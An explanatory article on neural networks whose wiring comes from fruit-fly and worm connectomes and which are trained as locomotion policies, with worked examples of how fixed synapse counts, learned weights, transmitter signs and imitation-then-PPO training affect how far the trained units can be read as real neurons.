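# Connectome-constrained neural networks as control policies, and what the wiring adds to their interpretability

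## Wiring diagrams, policies and what it means to interpret one

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses, or contact points, between them. Researchers reconstruct it from electron microscope images of thinly sliced tissue. A connectome-constrained neural network is an artificial network whose permitted connections come from such a map instead of an engineer's design. Several groups have trained these networks as control policies, mostly using the wiring of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. As a control policy, the network receives sensor readings from a simulated body or a robot and returns commands for its joints or motors.

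People build these policies for two reasons. Evolution shaped the wiring to move a body, so a network that starts from it might learn faster or perform better. The network's units also correspond to neurons that biologists have named and often studied, so the trained network might be easier to explain. The two claims need separate evidence, because a network could have either advantage without the other.

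### What a connectome contains

The best-known adult fly map is FlyWire, a reconstruction of one female's brain. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) report 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. Software traced the neurons through the images, and proofreaders then spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. The main result is a table of the number of synapses from each neuron to every other, and most entries are zero. A connection typically has fewer than ten synapses, though 15,837 have more than a hundred. The software sometimes detects synapses that don't exist, so the FlyWire group ignores connections of fewer than five synapses in its own analyses, which leaves about 2.7 million connections.

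Each neuron also has a cell type label, which groups it with neurons of similar shape and wiring. FlyWire has more than 8,400 such types. A second label records whether the neuron carries signals into the mapped tissue (afferent), carries them out (efferent), or has all its synapses within that tissue (intrinsic). About 85% of the neurons in the fly's brain are intrinsic and about 1% are efferent. A classifier also predicts from the images which neurotransmitter, or signalling chemical, each neuron releases.

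Modellers use a connection's neurotransmitter to guess its sign, meaning whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron, but they differ on glutamate. Dorkenwald and colleagues treat acetylcholine as excitatory, and GABA and glutamate as inhibitory. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds the locomotion policy FlyGM on the FlyWire map and treats glutamate as excitatory.

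Other maps vary widely in size. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* gives the synapse counts for its standard map. Winding, Pedigo and colleagues (2023), in *The connectome of an insect brain*, mapped the brain of a newly hatched fly larva. FlyWire stops at the neck, so it lacks the motor neurons that control the legs, which lie in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. Two newer maps cover both the brain and the nerve cord. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, describe a female map called BANC. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system*, describe a male one, which Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call the largest brain map to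 date by number of neurons.

| Map | Tissue | Neurons | Synapses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, adult | Whole nervous system | 302 | 6,393 chemical, 890 electrical | *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* |
| Fly larva | Brain | 3,016 | About 548,000 | Winding and colleagues |
| FlyWire, adult female fly | Brain | 139,255 | 54.5 million | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| BANC, adult female fly | Brain and nerve cord | About 160,000 expected; 155,916 at least roughly proofread | 18% of detected synapses join two identified cells | Bates and colleagues |
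| Male adult fly | Brain and nerve cord | 166,691 | About 125 million | Berg and colleagues; Januszewski and Jain |

The synapse column is a poor guide to how much wiring an animal has. FlyWire's software found around 130 million synapses, but well under half of them have a proofread neuron on both sides. In the male map, the share is 40%. The missing neurons are mostly due to fine twigs that nobody has yet attached to a neuron. Dorkenwald and colleagues still expect the FlyWire map to contain nearly all connections of more than nine synapses, but a weak connection that is absent from the map may exist in the fly.

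### What the map leaves out

A synapse count is only a rough measure of a connection's strength. Simulations commonly assume that strength is proportional to the count, but Dorkenwald and colleagues point out that one inhibitory synapse can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one, so two connections of twenty synapses each may have very different effects. Electron microscope images also do not show a neuron's threshold (how much input it needs before it responds) or its time constant (how quickly the effect of an input fades). Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in the review *Connectomes*, add that the images do not show plasticity or neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine change how neurons respond to their other inputs. Even in the worm, researchers had to use a different kind of data to map this signalling. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* infers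 it from records of which cells express the genes for making, transporting and receiving the chemicals.

Most fly data also lack gap junctions, the electrical synapses through which current passes directly from one cell to another. FlyWire's images are too coarse to show them. The neuroscientist Eve Marder told The Transmitter, in *Connectomics 2.0*, that a model without them will miss many parallel pathways. The worm map includes gap junctions, but the signs of its chemical synapses are still largely assumed.

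Another problem is that a connectome comes from one animal at one moment. This seems tolerable for the fly, since cell-type counts and strong connections largely agreed when the FlyWire consortium compared its map with an earlier partial map from another female. However, the main neurons of the mushroom body, a centre for learning, varied much more.

A recurrent network shows where these gaps end up. "Recurrent" means that the network has feedback connections, so its activity at one moment depends partly on its activity a moment before. Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, put a plain version on the male fly's wiring:

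h(t+1) = (1 − α) · h(t) + α · tanh( u(t) + W · h(t) )

Here h(t) is a list of 166,700 activity values, one per neuron, and u(t) is the outside input. W is a grid of weights, each setting how strongly one neuron drives another. The function tanh squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1, and α sets how fast new activity replaces old. In this model, the connectome determines only which entries of W may differ from zero, about 25.6 million out of nearly 28 billion, or fewer than one in a thousand. Training finds the size and sign of every permitted weight, and the modellers chose α and the tanh.

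Jin and colleagues instead keep the signed synapse counts as fixed weights and train a few parameters for each neuron to represent its excitability and gain, which the wiring map does not include. In both approaches, much of what determines the network's activity does not come from the microscopy data.

### A policy for a walking fly

A policy is a function that turns an agent's observations into actions. In the walking task of Jin and colleagues, the agent is a simulated fly in a physics engine. At every time step the policy receives 1,253 numbers, including joint angles and velocities, contact with the ground, two small greyscale images from the eyes, and the path that the fly should follow. It returns a mean and a spread for each of 59 actuator commands, which move the joints and control how firmly the feet stick. The spread lets the policy try slightly different movements during training.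 The engine then computes the body's next movement, the sensors produce new readings, and the cycle repeats.

Because learning to walk from scratch is slow, Jin and colleagues begin with imitation learning. They took an existing controller for the same body, an ordinary neural network not based on the fly's brain, and recorded its successful walks. Using this controller as the expert, they give the new policy the same observations and train it to match the expert's distribution of commands. Each recorded moment provides a correct answer, so errors are easy to measure. However, imitation only trains the policy to walk as well as the expert.

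Reinforcement learning supplies no right answers. The policy acts, the simulator gives it a reward, for instance for staying close to the target path, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The usual method here is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A second network estimates how much reward the fly can expect from its present situation. The advantage, A, measures how much better an action turned out than that estimate. PPO also computes r, the probability of the action under the updated policy divided by its probability under the old one, and maximises

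min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" holds r between the two limits. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a certain leg swing went better than expected, so that A is positive. Training gains by making that swing more likely, but only until it is 1.2 times as likely as before. Beyond that point the expression stops growing. For a swing that went badly, the gain from making it rarer stops at 0.8 times its old probability. The limits keep one lucky or unlucky stretch of walking from wrecking a gait that already works. Jin and colleagues add a small bonus for keeping some randomness in the actions.

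The imitation stage of training scores the network's commands and the PPO stage scores their consequences, but neither compares a unit's activity with that of the real neuron it is named after. A unit named after a motion-sensitive cell can therefore have any activity that helps the body walk, within the limits set by its connections.

### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Jin and colleagues list better interpretability among the benefits of their fly-brain policy. "Interpretability" can refer to at least four properties, and a network may have one without the others.

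The weakest is that the units have names before training begins. A unit in a connectome-constrained network comes with a cell type, a predicted transmitter, a list of partners and sometimes decades of literature, while a unit in an ordinary network has no known meaning until somebody studies it. This information helps an investigator decide where to look first. But the name describes the neuron's anatomy in the animal, and the investigator still has to find out what the unit does in the trained network.

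One can also use the maps to follow signals along known pathways, from a sense organ through identified cells to a muscle. Berg and colleagues calculated how much signal the wiring could carry from each sense to each group of muscles, and found that strong routes from smell to the front legs run through a descending neuron called DNp44. Their calculation ignores whether connections excite or inhibit. The existence of a route is also weak evidence that a policy uses it, because in FlyWire almost every neuron of the central brain can be reached from every sense. To learn which of the possible routes a policy uses, an investigator has to record the policy's activity while it runs, and preferably interrupt that activity.

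Interpretability could also mean that the model yields predictions about its internals that experimenters can test in a living animal. Flies are unusually well suited to such tests because geneticists have bred lines in which a single cell type can be switched on or off. The Transmitter describes a connectome-based simulation of taste in which sugar activated certain neurons known to help move the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. Silencing those neurons in living flies blocked the movement. Kyllmann and Keesey describe a case in which the wiring, without a simulation, revealed a third subtype of a visual neuron, Dm3, and suggested that the three subtypes belong to a circuit for detecting shapes. Recordings from living flies later supported that suggestion.

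Neither prediction came from a trained policy, and people have also drawn wrong conclusions from wiring. When Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin recorded from the fly's visual system, cell types that shared some of their connections did not necessarily respond alike. This third kind of interpretability offers a way to test predictions from wiring, which may turn out to be wrong.

The last property, which belongs to a set of networks, is whether an explanation of one network also holds for another with the same architecture, trained on the same task from a different random start. For example, turning left might depend on one descending cell type in the first network and on another in the second. Both networks walk and have the fly's wiring, but an explanation of turning based on the first would then apply only to that training run. Checking this requires an ensemble, such as the 50 copies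 of flyvis, a connectome-constrained model of the fly's vision that is not itself a policy. Even if the networks in an ensemble agree, this does not prove that the explanation holds for the animal, because they all share the same assumptions.

*The digital sphinx*, a preprint from the University of Washington that eLife published with its reviews, shows that having names does not guarantee the other three. The team attached a network based on the worm connectome, with its 302 identified neurons, to the simulated body of a fly. They kept the worm network fixed and used PPO to train the networks that carry signals into and out of it, and the fly walked. Every unit in the worm network has a name that a worm biologist would recognise. One can trace activity from one worm neuron to the next, but the whole route starts and ends in a fly's leg. No animal has such a pathway, so there is no animal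 in which to test a prediction about it. On retraining, one reviewer complained that the preprint has little analysis of how robust the result is.

The team built the sphinx as a warning and regards it as scientifically meaningless. They think a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's, because all the learning happens in the output stage. That is plausible, but they did not run this comparison, which the reviewers asked for. One reviewer also doubted that the model is as meaningless as the team claims. Worms crawl by rhythmic bending, so their wiring can produce rhythms, and the output stage may have learned to turn a worm's rhythm into a fly's steps. The same reviewer raised a harder question: if the team had used a fly brain and connected the senses correctly, could anyone have told from the trained model whether it was meaningful?

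Good performance, in walking or any other task, is not evidence for any of the four properties. The neurons' names come from the map and would be there however badly the fly walked. A high score does not show which pathway carried the signal or whether a living fly uses the same one, and one successful run does not show that a second would succeed in the same way. For example, Cho and colleagues trained their male-fly network to add whole numbers, and it correctly answered 93% of sums it had not seen before, but that does not make its labelled neurons an explanation of how flies do arithmetic.

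## From a wiring diagram to a trainable network

To turn a connectome into a trainable network, a modeller decides which values to take from it and which to leave to training. The five main ways of doing this range from keeping every measured synapse count to keeping only rough statistics of the wiring.

A circuit of four neurons is enough to show what most of these choices allow. Suppose a small animal has two touch sensors, L on its left side and R on its right. Both excite an interneuron, I, and an output neuron, O, which moves the body. I inhibits O. Each connection from a sensor has four synapses and the connection from I to O has eight. With senders in the columns and receivers in the rows, the signed counts form a matrix W:

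| | from L | from R | from I | from O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **to L** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **to R** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **to I** | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **to O** | 4 | 4 | −8 | 0 |

Five of the sixteen entries are nonzero, whereas all sixteen would be trainable in an unconstrained recurrent network. A sensor's activity is 1 while something touches its side and 0 otherwise.

### Fixed counts, trained neurons

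FlyGM, the walking policy of Jin and colleagues, keeps the signed counts as fixed weights, each equal to a connection's excitatory synapses minus its inhibitory ones. Each neuron v has a state made of 32 numbers, and the network updates all the states in two steps:

M = W · H(t)

h_v(t+1) = f( M_v , η_v )

H(t) holds the states of all the neurons, so M_v is the total input to neuron v, with each partner's state weighted by its synapse count. The function f is a small neural network that all the neurons share. Each neuron v also has its own descriptor η_v, a list of trained numbers, so two neurons can respond differently to the same input.

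For the four-neuron circuit, shrink each state to one number, let the descriptor be a threshold b, and let f be max(0, M − b). There are four thresholds to train, but touch alone sets L and R, so only two of them matter. Keep O's threshold at 0 and vary I's:

- At 8, I never responds. O's activity is 4 for one touch and 8 for two, so it counts touches.
- At 4, a single touch leaves I silent and O at 4. Touching both sides drives I to 4, which lowers O's input to 8 − 32 and silences it. Once the activity has settled, O responds only to a touch on one side.
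- At 0, O responds for one time step, before the inhibition arrives, and then stops. It detects the start of a touch.

The matrix is the same in all three cases. Only the threshold differs, and the map does not include it.

Jin and colleagues take their fixed matrix, W, from *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024), which models the activity of the whole brain as r(t+1) = W · r(t). Pospisil and colleagues warn that signed synapse counts are rarely the best linear description of real neurons. The counts would be the best description if neurons differed little in voltage, time constant and conductance per synapse.

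FlyGM's descriptors can make up for some of these differences, but they also loosen the link to anatomy. A neuron can send different signals on its 32 channels, and its targets can respond to different channels. Since f is a trained network, its output may fall as its input rises. A fixed weight of −8 from I to O therefore does not guarantee that I suppresses O in the trained policy.

### One learned weight per connection

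The network of Cho and colleagues, at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), takes from the male fly's map only which neurons connect. It has 25,582,938 connections between its 166,700 neurons, about 0.09% of the possible ones, and training sets one number θ for each. The update equation is the tanh one introduced earlier, with the weights

W_ij = θ_ij / √d_i

Here d_i is the number of inputs to neuron i, and dividing by its square root keeps neurons with many inputs from saturating at the start of training. Each θ starts as a random number, so a connection of one synapse is initialized the same way as a connection of several hundred. The mappings into and out of the network are fixed, so training changes only the θ values. A fully connected network with that many weights would have just 5,058 units.

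The signs of the weights are also unconstrained. Based on Dale's law, biologists expect a neuron to release a single fast-acting transmitter, so it should either excite most of its targets or inhibit most of them. In the KAIST network, a neuron can excite one target and inhibit another.

The four-neuron circuit has five weights to train under this design. If L excites O, R inhibits O and the other weights are zero, O is positive for a touch on the left and negative for a touch on the right. The fixed counts could not produce this steering command because L and R have identical connections. With different weights, the network can also detect a one-sided touch. If the weights are 3 from each of L and R to I, −1 from each of L and R to O, and 2 from I to O (leaving out the division by √d), one touch gives O an activity of about 0.76 and two touches give almost exactly zero.

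In that solution, every connection onto O has the opposite sign from the animal's. With tanh units and no thresholds, the animal's signs cannot produce a positive response to one-sided touch, whatever the size of the weights. The trained network would therefore produce the correct behavior with the correct wiring, but through a mechanism that the animal cannot have.

*Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2026) uses a variant that limits how far training can move each weight. It multiplies each connection's synapse count by a trained gain whose magnitude cannot exceed 1, so the weight from L to O could shrink from 4 but not grow beyond it. The measured counts also contribute on their own, since the model distinguished blue circles from yellow ones with 92% accuracy before any training.

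### Parameters shared by cell type

flyvis is the model of fly vision that Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, trained to estimate optic flow, meaning the speed and direction in which each part of an image moves. It is not a policy, but much of the evidence on interpretability comes from it. It covers 64 cell types from the fly's motion pathways.

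The fly's visual system repeats nearly the same circuit behind each facet of the eye. Lappalainen and colleagues pieced together a local wiring diagram from partial reconstructions and copied it across 721 columns in a hexagonal grid. The result has 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections. The voltage V_i of neuron i follows

τ · dV_i/dt = −V_i + Σ_j s_ij + V_rest + e_i

s_ij = α · σ · N_ij · max(0, V_j)

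The time constant τ sets how quickly the neuron reacts, V_rest is its resting potential, and e_i is the light input, which only the photoreceptors receive. The current s_ij from neuron j depends on the synapse count N_ij and the sign σ, both fixed, and on a trained strength per synapse, α.

All neurons of a type share τ and V_rest, and all connections from one type to another share α. Five synapses from an Mi1 cell to a T4 cell are therefore half as strong as ten synapses between another Mi1 cell and T4 cell. Connections from Tm3 cells to T4 cells have their own α, so five of those synapses could be stronger or weaker than either.

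This gives 65 time constants, 65 resting potentials and 604 connection-class strengths, or 734 trained parameters. There are 65 rather than 64 because one very large cell, CT1, counts as two separate units. Lappalainen and colleagues show where the savings come from:

| Assumption added | Parameters to train |
|---|---|
| None: any neuron may connect to any other | About 2.2 billion |
| Every column has the same circuit | About 3 million |
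| Connections reach only nearby columns | About 385,000 |
| Only the 604 observed connection classes exist | About 55,000 |
| Strength is proportional to synapse count within a class | 734 |

Most of the reduction comes from repeating the circuit, which relies more on assuming that the eye is regular than on measuring each neuron. The count of 734 parameters also excludes the decoder, a separate network that estimates optic flow from the activity of 34 units. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) reports 7,427 parameters for the decoder, about ten times as many as the fly part has. However, the decoder receives only one moment of activity at a time, and detecting motion requires comparing two, so the fly part has to make that comparison.

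In the four-neuron circuit, L and R are the same type, so there are three types and three connection classes. Each type has a time constant and a resting potential, and each class has a strength, which makes nine parameters in all. Giving each connection its own weight would take only five parameters. But if the animal had a hundred copies of the circuit, that design would need 500 weights, while the type-based design would still need nine parameters.

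A resting potential of −4 in I makes O a detector of one-sided touch, as the threshold did. With a resting potential of 0 and strengths of 1, the time constant of I sets how long O responds. If O is fast, its drive stays positive for about 0.13 of I's time constant after a single touch, so making I ten times slower makes the response about ten times longer. No choice of parameters can produce the steering command, because L and R share both their parameters and their synapse counts.

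Sharing parameters works only if the cell types are right. Lappalainen and colleagues merged the four subtypes of T4 into one, and did the same for T5, without worsening the model's predictions of neural activity. When they merged all the types into just three (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed), the predictions became as poor as those of a model with random parameters.

### A fully fixed reservoir

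A reservoir is a recurrent network that training leaves alone. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Biological Processing Units*, make one from the signed synapse counts of the fly larva's brain:

h(t+1) = max( 0, W · h(t) + P · x(t) )

y(t) = R · o(t)

The trained matrix P feeds the input x into 430 sensory neurons. Activity then spreads through 2,304 internal neurons, and the trained matrix R turns the activity o of 218 output neurons into an answer y. The worm network in *The digital sphinx* also stayed fixed while training changed everything around it.

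The four-neuron circuit has no internal parameters left to train. With no thresholds, O responds to the start of a touch and then stops. A readout from O alone can only rescale that response. A readout from all four neurons has four weights and can produce the steering command by subtracting R's activity from L's.

It can't detect a one-sided touch, though. After the activity settles, I is four times the sum of L and R, and O is zero, so no weighted sum of the four can be high for one touch and zero for two. If training also sets P, the task becomes possible, because P can make L respond only when the left side is touched and the right is not. But then the detection happens in the input mapping, before any signal reaches I.

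The table compares the four versions of the circuit, with touch driving L and R directly:

| Fixed | Trained | Free parameters | Detects one-sided touch? | Tells left from right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed counts | A threshold per neuron | 4 | Yes | No |
| Which neurons connect | A weight per connection | 5 | Yes, with reversed signs | Yes |
| Signs, and counts within each class | Two numbers per type, one per class | 9 | Yes | No |
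| The whole network | A readout from all four neurons | 4 | No | Yes |

### The wiring as a loose prior

The loosest designs do not hold the network to any individual connection. Pospisil and colleagues want to learn how strongly each fly neuron affects every other by stimulating neurons with lasers and recording the results. Before seeing any data, they assume that each weight w lies near the signed synapse count c times a scale s:

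w ~ Normal( s · c, γ² )

For a neuron with a single input, the best estimate is then a weighted average,

w = ( D · w_data + s · c / γ² ) / ( D + 1/γ² )

where w_data is the estimate from the recordings alone and D grows with the length of the recording and shrinks with its noise. If the map suggests 4, the data suggest 2 and the two carry equal weight, the answer is 3. A small γ keeps w near the map and a large one leaves it to the data. Even a zero can change, which is useful if the reconstruction missed a synapse. In simulations of a whole fly brain, the estimates without this prior had at least ten times the squared error for the same amount of data. Someone training a policy could use the same idea by adding a penalty of (w − s · c)² / 2γ² to the training loss for each weight.

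One can also discard the individual connections and keep their statistics. Yu and colleagues sort the larva's neurons into sensory, internal and output pools. For each ordered pair of pools they measure the density ω of the wiring and the share p of connections that are excitatory. They then draw new neurons at random, with the number of synapses from u to v following

N_uv ~ Poisson( θ_u · θ_v · ω )

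where θ_u and θ_v reflect how strongly u tends to send and v to receive. A weighted coin with probability p decides the sign. Yu and colleagues used this to enlarge the reservoir up to fivefold around the intact original, and the enlarged network follows the same update equation. An added neuron belongs to a pool but corresponds to no neuron in any animal, so an investigator can't look it up.

### Where the signs come from

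All the designs that fix signs depend on a chain of inference, because human experts can't reliably tell an insect synapse's transmitter from an electron microscope image. Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, trained an image classifier to choose between acetylcholine, glutamate, GABA, serotonin, dopamine and octopamine, using synapses from neurons whose transmitter was known from other methods. It correctly classified 87% of individual synapses in the test set. A majority vote over each neuron's synapses, which assumes that a neuron uses one transmitter throughout, gave the correct transmitter for 94% of neurons.

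The remaining errors are concentrated in certain cell types. The classifier labels Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the mushroom body, as dopaminergic when they release acetylcholine, and many first-order sensory neurons as serotonergic when they too release acetylcholine. The modeller then has to convert transmitters into signs, and the conversions differ:

| Transmitter | FlyGM | Pospisil and colleagues | flyvis |
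|---|---|---|---|
| Acetylcholine | + | + | + |
| GABA | − | − | − |
| Glutamate | + | − | − |
| Histamine | + | Not listed | − |
| Dopamine | Not listed | + | Not listed |
| Serotonin, octopamine | Not listed | − | Not listed |

Under the rule used by Pospisil and colleagues, a mislabelled Kenyon cell still happens to get the correct sign, but a mislabelled sensory neuron is treated as inhibitory when it should be excitatory. Jin and colleagues describe their signs as consistent with that method, but the two groups treat glutamate differently.

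The physiological evidence mostly favours giving glutamate a minus sign. According to the review *The Neurotransmitters Involved in Drosophila Alcohol-Induced Behaviors*, glutamate is the main excitatory transmitter at the fly's nerve-muscle synapses, but researchers have not firmly established that it excites neurons in the brain. In the olfactory and visual systems, it inhibits them through a chloride channel called GluClα. *A highly conserved A-to-I RNA editing event within the glutamate-gated chloride channel* (2024) reports direct recordings of the currents that glutamate evokes in the fly's olfactory projection neurons. It also cites earlier work in which reducing GluClα in these neurons strengthened some of their responses to odours. The nerve-muscle synapses, where glutamate is excitatory, lie outside the brain map that FlyGM uses.

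The case against giving histamine a positive sign is at least as strong. Fly photoreceptors release histamine, and the receptor gene *ort* encodes a chloride channel that histamine opens. In flyvis, as in recordings from flies, a flash of light lowers the voltage of L1 and L2, two cell types that receive direct input from the photoreceptors. With a positive sign, the flash would raise it. The classifier also has no histamine option, so every photoreceptor's label is wrong unless somebody corrects it.

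Assigning each transmitter a single sign is a simplification. R8 photoreceptors appear to release both acetylcholine and histamine, so Lappalainen and colleagues make R8 output negative onto cell types that express *ort* and positive onto the others.

### What a wrong sign does to an explanation

Suppose neuron I in the four-neuron circuit releases glutamate, and a modeller enters its connection to neuron O as +8. If training sets only the thresholds, O can no longer detect a one-sided touch, because a second touch can never reduce its input. A larger network could probably learn the task through another neuron, and an investigator would then credit that neuron with the role that neuron I plays in the animal.

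The model would also predict that silencing I weakens O, when in the animal it would strengthen O. Signs multiply along a chain of neurons, so one wrong sign reverses the predicted effect of the whole pathway. Two wrong signs cancel at the end of the chain, but the neurons between them still have the wrong activity.

FlyGM could perform well even if some of its signs were wrong. Jin and colleagues trained a version in which every connection had a weight of 1, with no signs or counts. When it walked straight at the slower test speed, its heading was off by 4.91 degrees on average, against 4.96 for the full model. In the sharpest turns tested, the signed counts helped, with an error of 8.29 degrees against 11.00. But this test removes signs and counts together, so it does not show how much the signs contribute or whether FlyGM's signs are correct. Until somebody retrains FlyGM with glutamate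 and histamine as inhibitory, any account of it that depends on whether a glutamatergic neuron excites its target is doubtful.

### How much still follows from the anatomy

Lappalainen and colleagues tested what happens when training has to find something that flyvis normally takes from measurement. They trained further sets of 50 networks on the same task and compared the units with recordings from flies. Networks with measured signs still predicted which cell types prefer brightening and which prefer darkening, but networks that learned the signs did not predict this reliably. When training fixed which cells connect but had to find the synapse counts, the networks could still predict which cells are sensitive to the direction of motion, but they got the preferred direction wrong.

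Some learning is still necessary. When the networks had all the wiring but random values for the parameters that are normally trained, they did well at predicting the preference for brightening or darkening but poorly at predicting direction.

In a simulation by the same group, a connectome predicted neural activity better when it left fewer weights free. The group built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, treated each as an animal with a known connectome, and trained a second network with the same connections on the same task. When each neuron had 10% of its possible connections, the activity of matching neurons in the two networks had a median correlation of 0.85. At 80%, it was 0.38. Giving the second network a noisy estimate of each connection's strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density.

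The KAIST network's connection density is far below 10%, but the network is also much larger, and each neuron still has about 153 inputs on average. Training can give each input's weight any size and either sign, so the units keep little from the fly except which partners they connect to. A unit that corresponds to a GABA-releasing neuron may excite everything it connects to, and an investigator can find out only by looking at the trained weights.

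## Training a fly-brain network to walk and fly

Jin and colleagues keep the synapse counts fixed when they train FlyGM to walk. They train the shared network, the neurons' descriptors, and the networks that carry signals into and out of the fly graph. How much the wiring contributes to the walking depends on what these trained parts do and how much of the walking was already in the training data.

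### One control step

Each control step in the walking task starts with 1,253 observations. Of these, 286 describe the body, including joint angles, accelerations and contact with the ground. Another 512 are the pixels of two 16 × 16 images from the eyes. The other 455, more than a third of the input, give the path the fly should follow, as 65 positions and 65 orientations. These steering instructions do not come from any sense organ.

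The encoder, a single trained layer with about 40,000 weights, compresses the normalised observations x into 32 numbers:

x̃ = max( 0, E · x + c )

A second trained layer, the gate, mixes these numbers into the state h_v of every afferent neuron v:

h_v ← tanh( G · [ h_v , x̃ ] + b )

The square brackets mean that the neuron's 32 numbers and the encoder's 32 are joined into one list. All of FlyGM's roughly 19,000 afferent neurons receive the same x̃ through the same G, so a unit named after a smell neuron receives information about the legs. At this point the afferent neurons differ only in the states they already had.

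Each pass of the two-step update described earlier moves activity one connection further through the graph. In the four-neuron circuit above, a touch would reach I on the first pass, and I's inhibition would reach O on the second. The published algorithm shows one pass per control step, but the settings list four message-passing layers, so FlyGM presumably makes four passes before each command. A signal could then cross at most four connections within a control step. It can still follow a longer route over more than one step, because the states carry over.

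The paper is also inconsistent about how a neuron's state updates. In the main equation, the new state depends only on the input from partners and the descriptor, so a neuron can retain a signal only if other neurons send it back. The update in the appendix also includes the neuron's previous state. Anyone looking for memory in the trained network would first need to check which update the code uses.

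Finally, the decoder reads the states of the roughly 1,500 efferent neurons, nearly 48,000 numbers in all:

( μ , σ ) = Dec( h of all efferent neurons )

Dec is a trained multilayer network, and μ and σ are the means and spreads of the 59 actuator commands.

### The simulated body

These commands move a simulated body called flybody, which Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues built from microscope images of a female fly (*Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, 2025). It has 67 rigid segments and can move in 102 independent ways. The team estimated the segments' masses by weighing 52 flies in bulk and removing the wings, legs, heads and thoraxes in turn. The physics engine MuJoCo calculates how the body moves under gravity, contact and actuator forces. The team added simplified models of the air around the wings and of the sticky feet that let flies climb walls.

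In walking, most commands are target joint positions, and the simulator calculates the force needed to approach them. Vaxenburg and colleagues warn against treating these commands as biologically meaningful, because muscles don't work this way, and recommend interpreting only the resulting torques, or turning forces. The warning also applies to FlyGM. If the activity of one of its efferent units closely follows a command, the unit is tracking the target angle of a simulated joint. This doesn't imply that the neuron of the same name would track a muscle's activity.

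### Where the demonstrations come from

Jin and colleagues use experts that come with flybody. These are feedforward networks, in which signals pass from input to output without loops. The walking expert has three layers of 512 units.

Vaxenburg and colleagues trained the walking expert on about 64 minutes of video of freely walking flies, filmed from above at 150 frames per second. Software tracked the body in two dimensions, and the team used 13 of the tracked points, including the six leg tips. Overhead video doesn't show how high a fly lifts its feet, so they assumed that each foot traces a sine-shaped arc during a step, with heights estimated from a separate side-view video. They then found joint angles that fitted the points. They trained the network by reinforcement learning for about a billion simulation steps, rewarding it for following the real fly's path and matching its leg movements.

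The only suitable flight recordings came from a larger species, *Drosophila hydei*. The training set was 43 seconds long, and half of it mirrored the other half. The reward covered the body's path and orientation but not the recorded wing angles.

The two projects use imitation differently. The experts learned to reproduce the movements of flies and had to find the actuator commands that would produce them. FlyGM first learns to reproduce those commands, so the flies influence it only indirectly, through the experts' artificial networks.

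### Copying the expert, then improving on it

Jin and colleagues ran the experts along the recorded paths and kept only successful episodes of more than 100 steps. At each recorded moment, the expert's output for an actuator is a normal distribution with mean μ_t and spread σ_t. FlyGM's is another, with mean μ_s and spread σ_s. Training minimises

D + λ · [ ( μ_s − μ_t )² + α · ( log σ_s − log σ_t )² ]

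added up over the actuators. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a single actuator it is

D = log( σ_s / σ_t ) + ( σ_t² + ( μ_t − μ_s )² ) / 2σ_s² − ½

On its own, D lets the network reduce its loss without improving its command. Suppose the expert's spread is 0.1 and FlyGM's mean is off by 0.3. If FlyGM's spread is also 0.1, D is 4.5. Widening the spread to about 0.32 cuts D to 1.15, although the mean is just as wrong. The squared terms discourage this by penalising the wrong mean directly, along with the change in spread. Their weight λ starts at 10 and falls to zero, so D dominates later in training. D is useful at that stage because it penalises the same error more when the spreads are narrow. An error of 0.05 adds 0.125 to D when both spreads are 0.1, but only 0.005 when both are 0.5. FlyGM therefore copies most closely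 the commands in which the expert varies least.

In the second stage, PPO, FlyGM can depart from the expert wherever that increases its reward. However, Jin and colleagues follow flybody's default set-up, in which the walking reward depends on the legs as well as the path, so this stage probably favours fly-like steps too. They don't report how well FlyGM walked after imitation alone, so it's hard to tell how much of the final behaviour is copied.

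Starting the network as a copy of the expert affects what one can conclude from its activity. The expert's commands depend only on the current observations, so a perfect copy would not need the fly brain's feedback connections for memory. If the activity of units in FlyGM rises and falls with each step, this is weak evidence that they generate the rhythm, because the moving legs send rhythmic signals back to the network. The worm neurons in *The digital sphinx* cycled for this reason while the fly body walked.

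The expert also does a job that, in a living fly, belongs largely to the ventral nerve cord rather than the brain. Vaxenburg and colleagues compare their controllers to the nerve cord because both turn a general instruction about where to go into detailed limb movements. FlyGM's map covers only the brain, so Jin and colleagues have trained a brain's wiring, with a decoder attached, to do this job. Even a correct account of how FlyGM coordinates its legs might therefore not describe anything that happens in a living fly's brain.

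Jin and colleagues added the two eye images to flybody's walking task, but the original expert had no visual input, so copying its commands does little to train FlyGM to use the images. More than 77,000 of FlyGM's neurons, over half the network, belong to the optic classes. PPO could have trained FlyGM to use vision, but the labels alone are not evidence that these neurons process images in the trained policy. A simple test would be to blank the images and see whether the walking changes.

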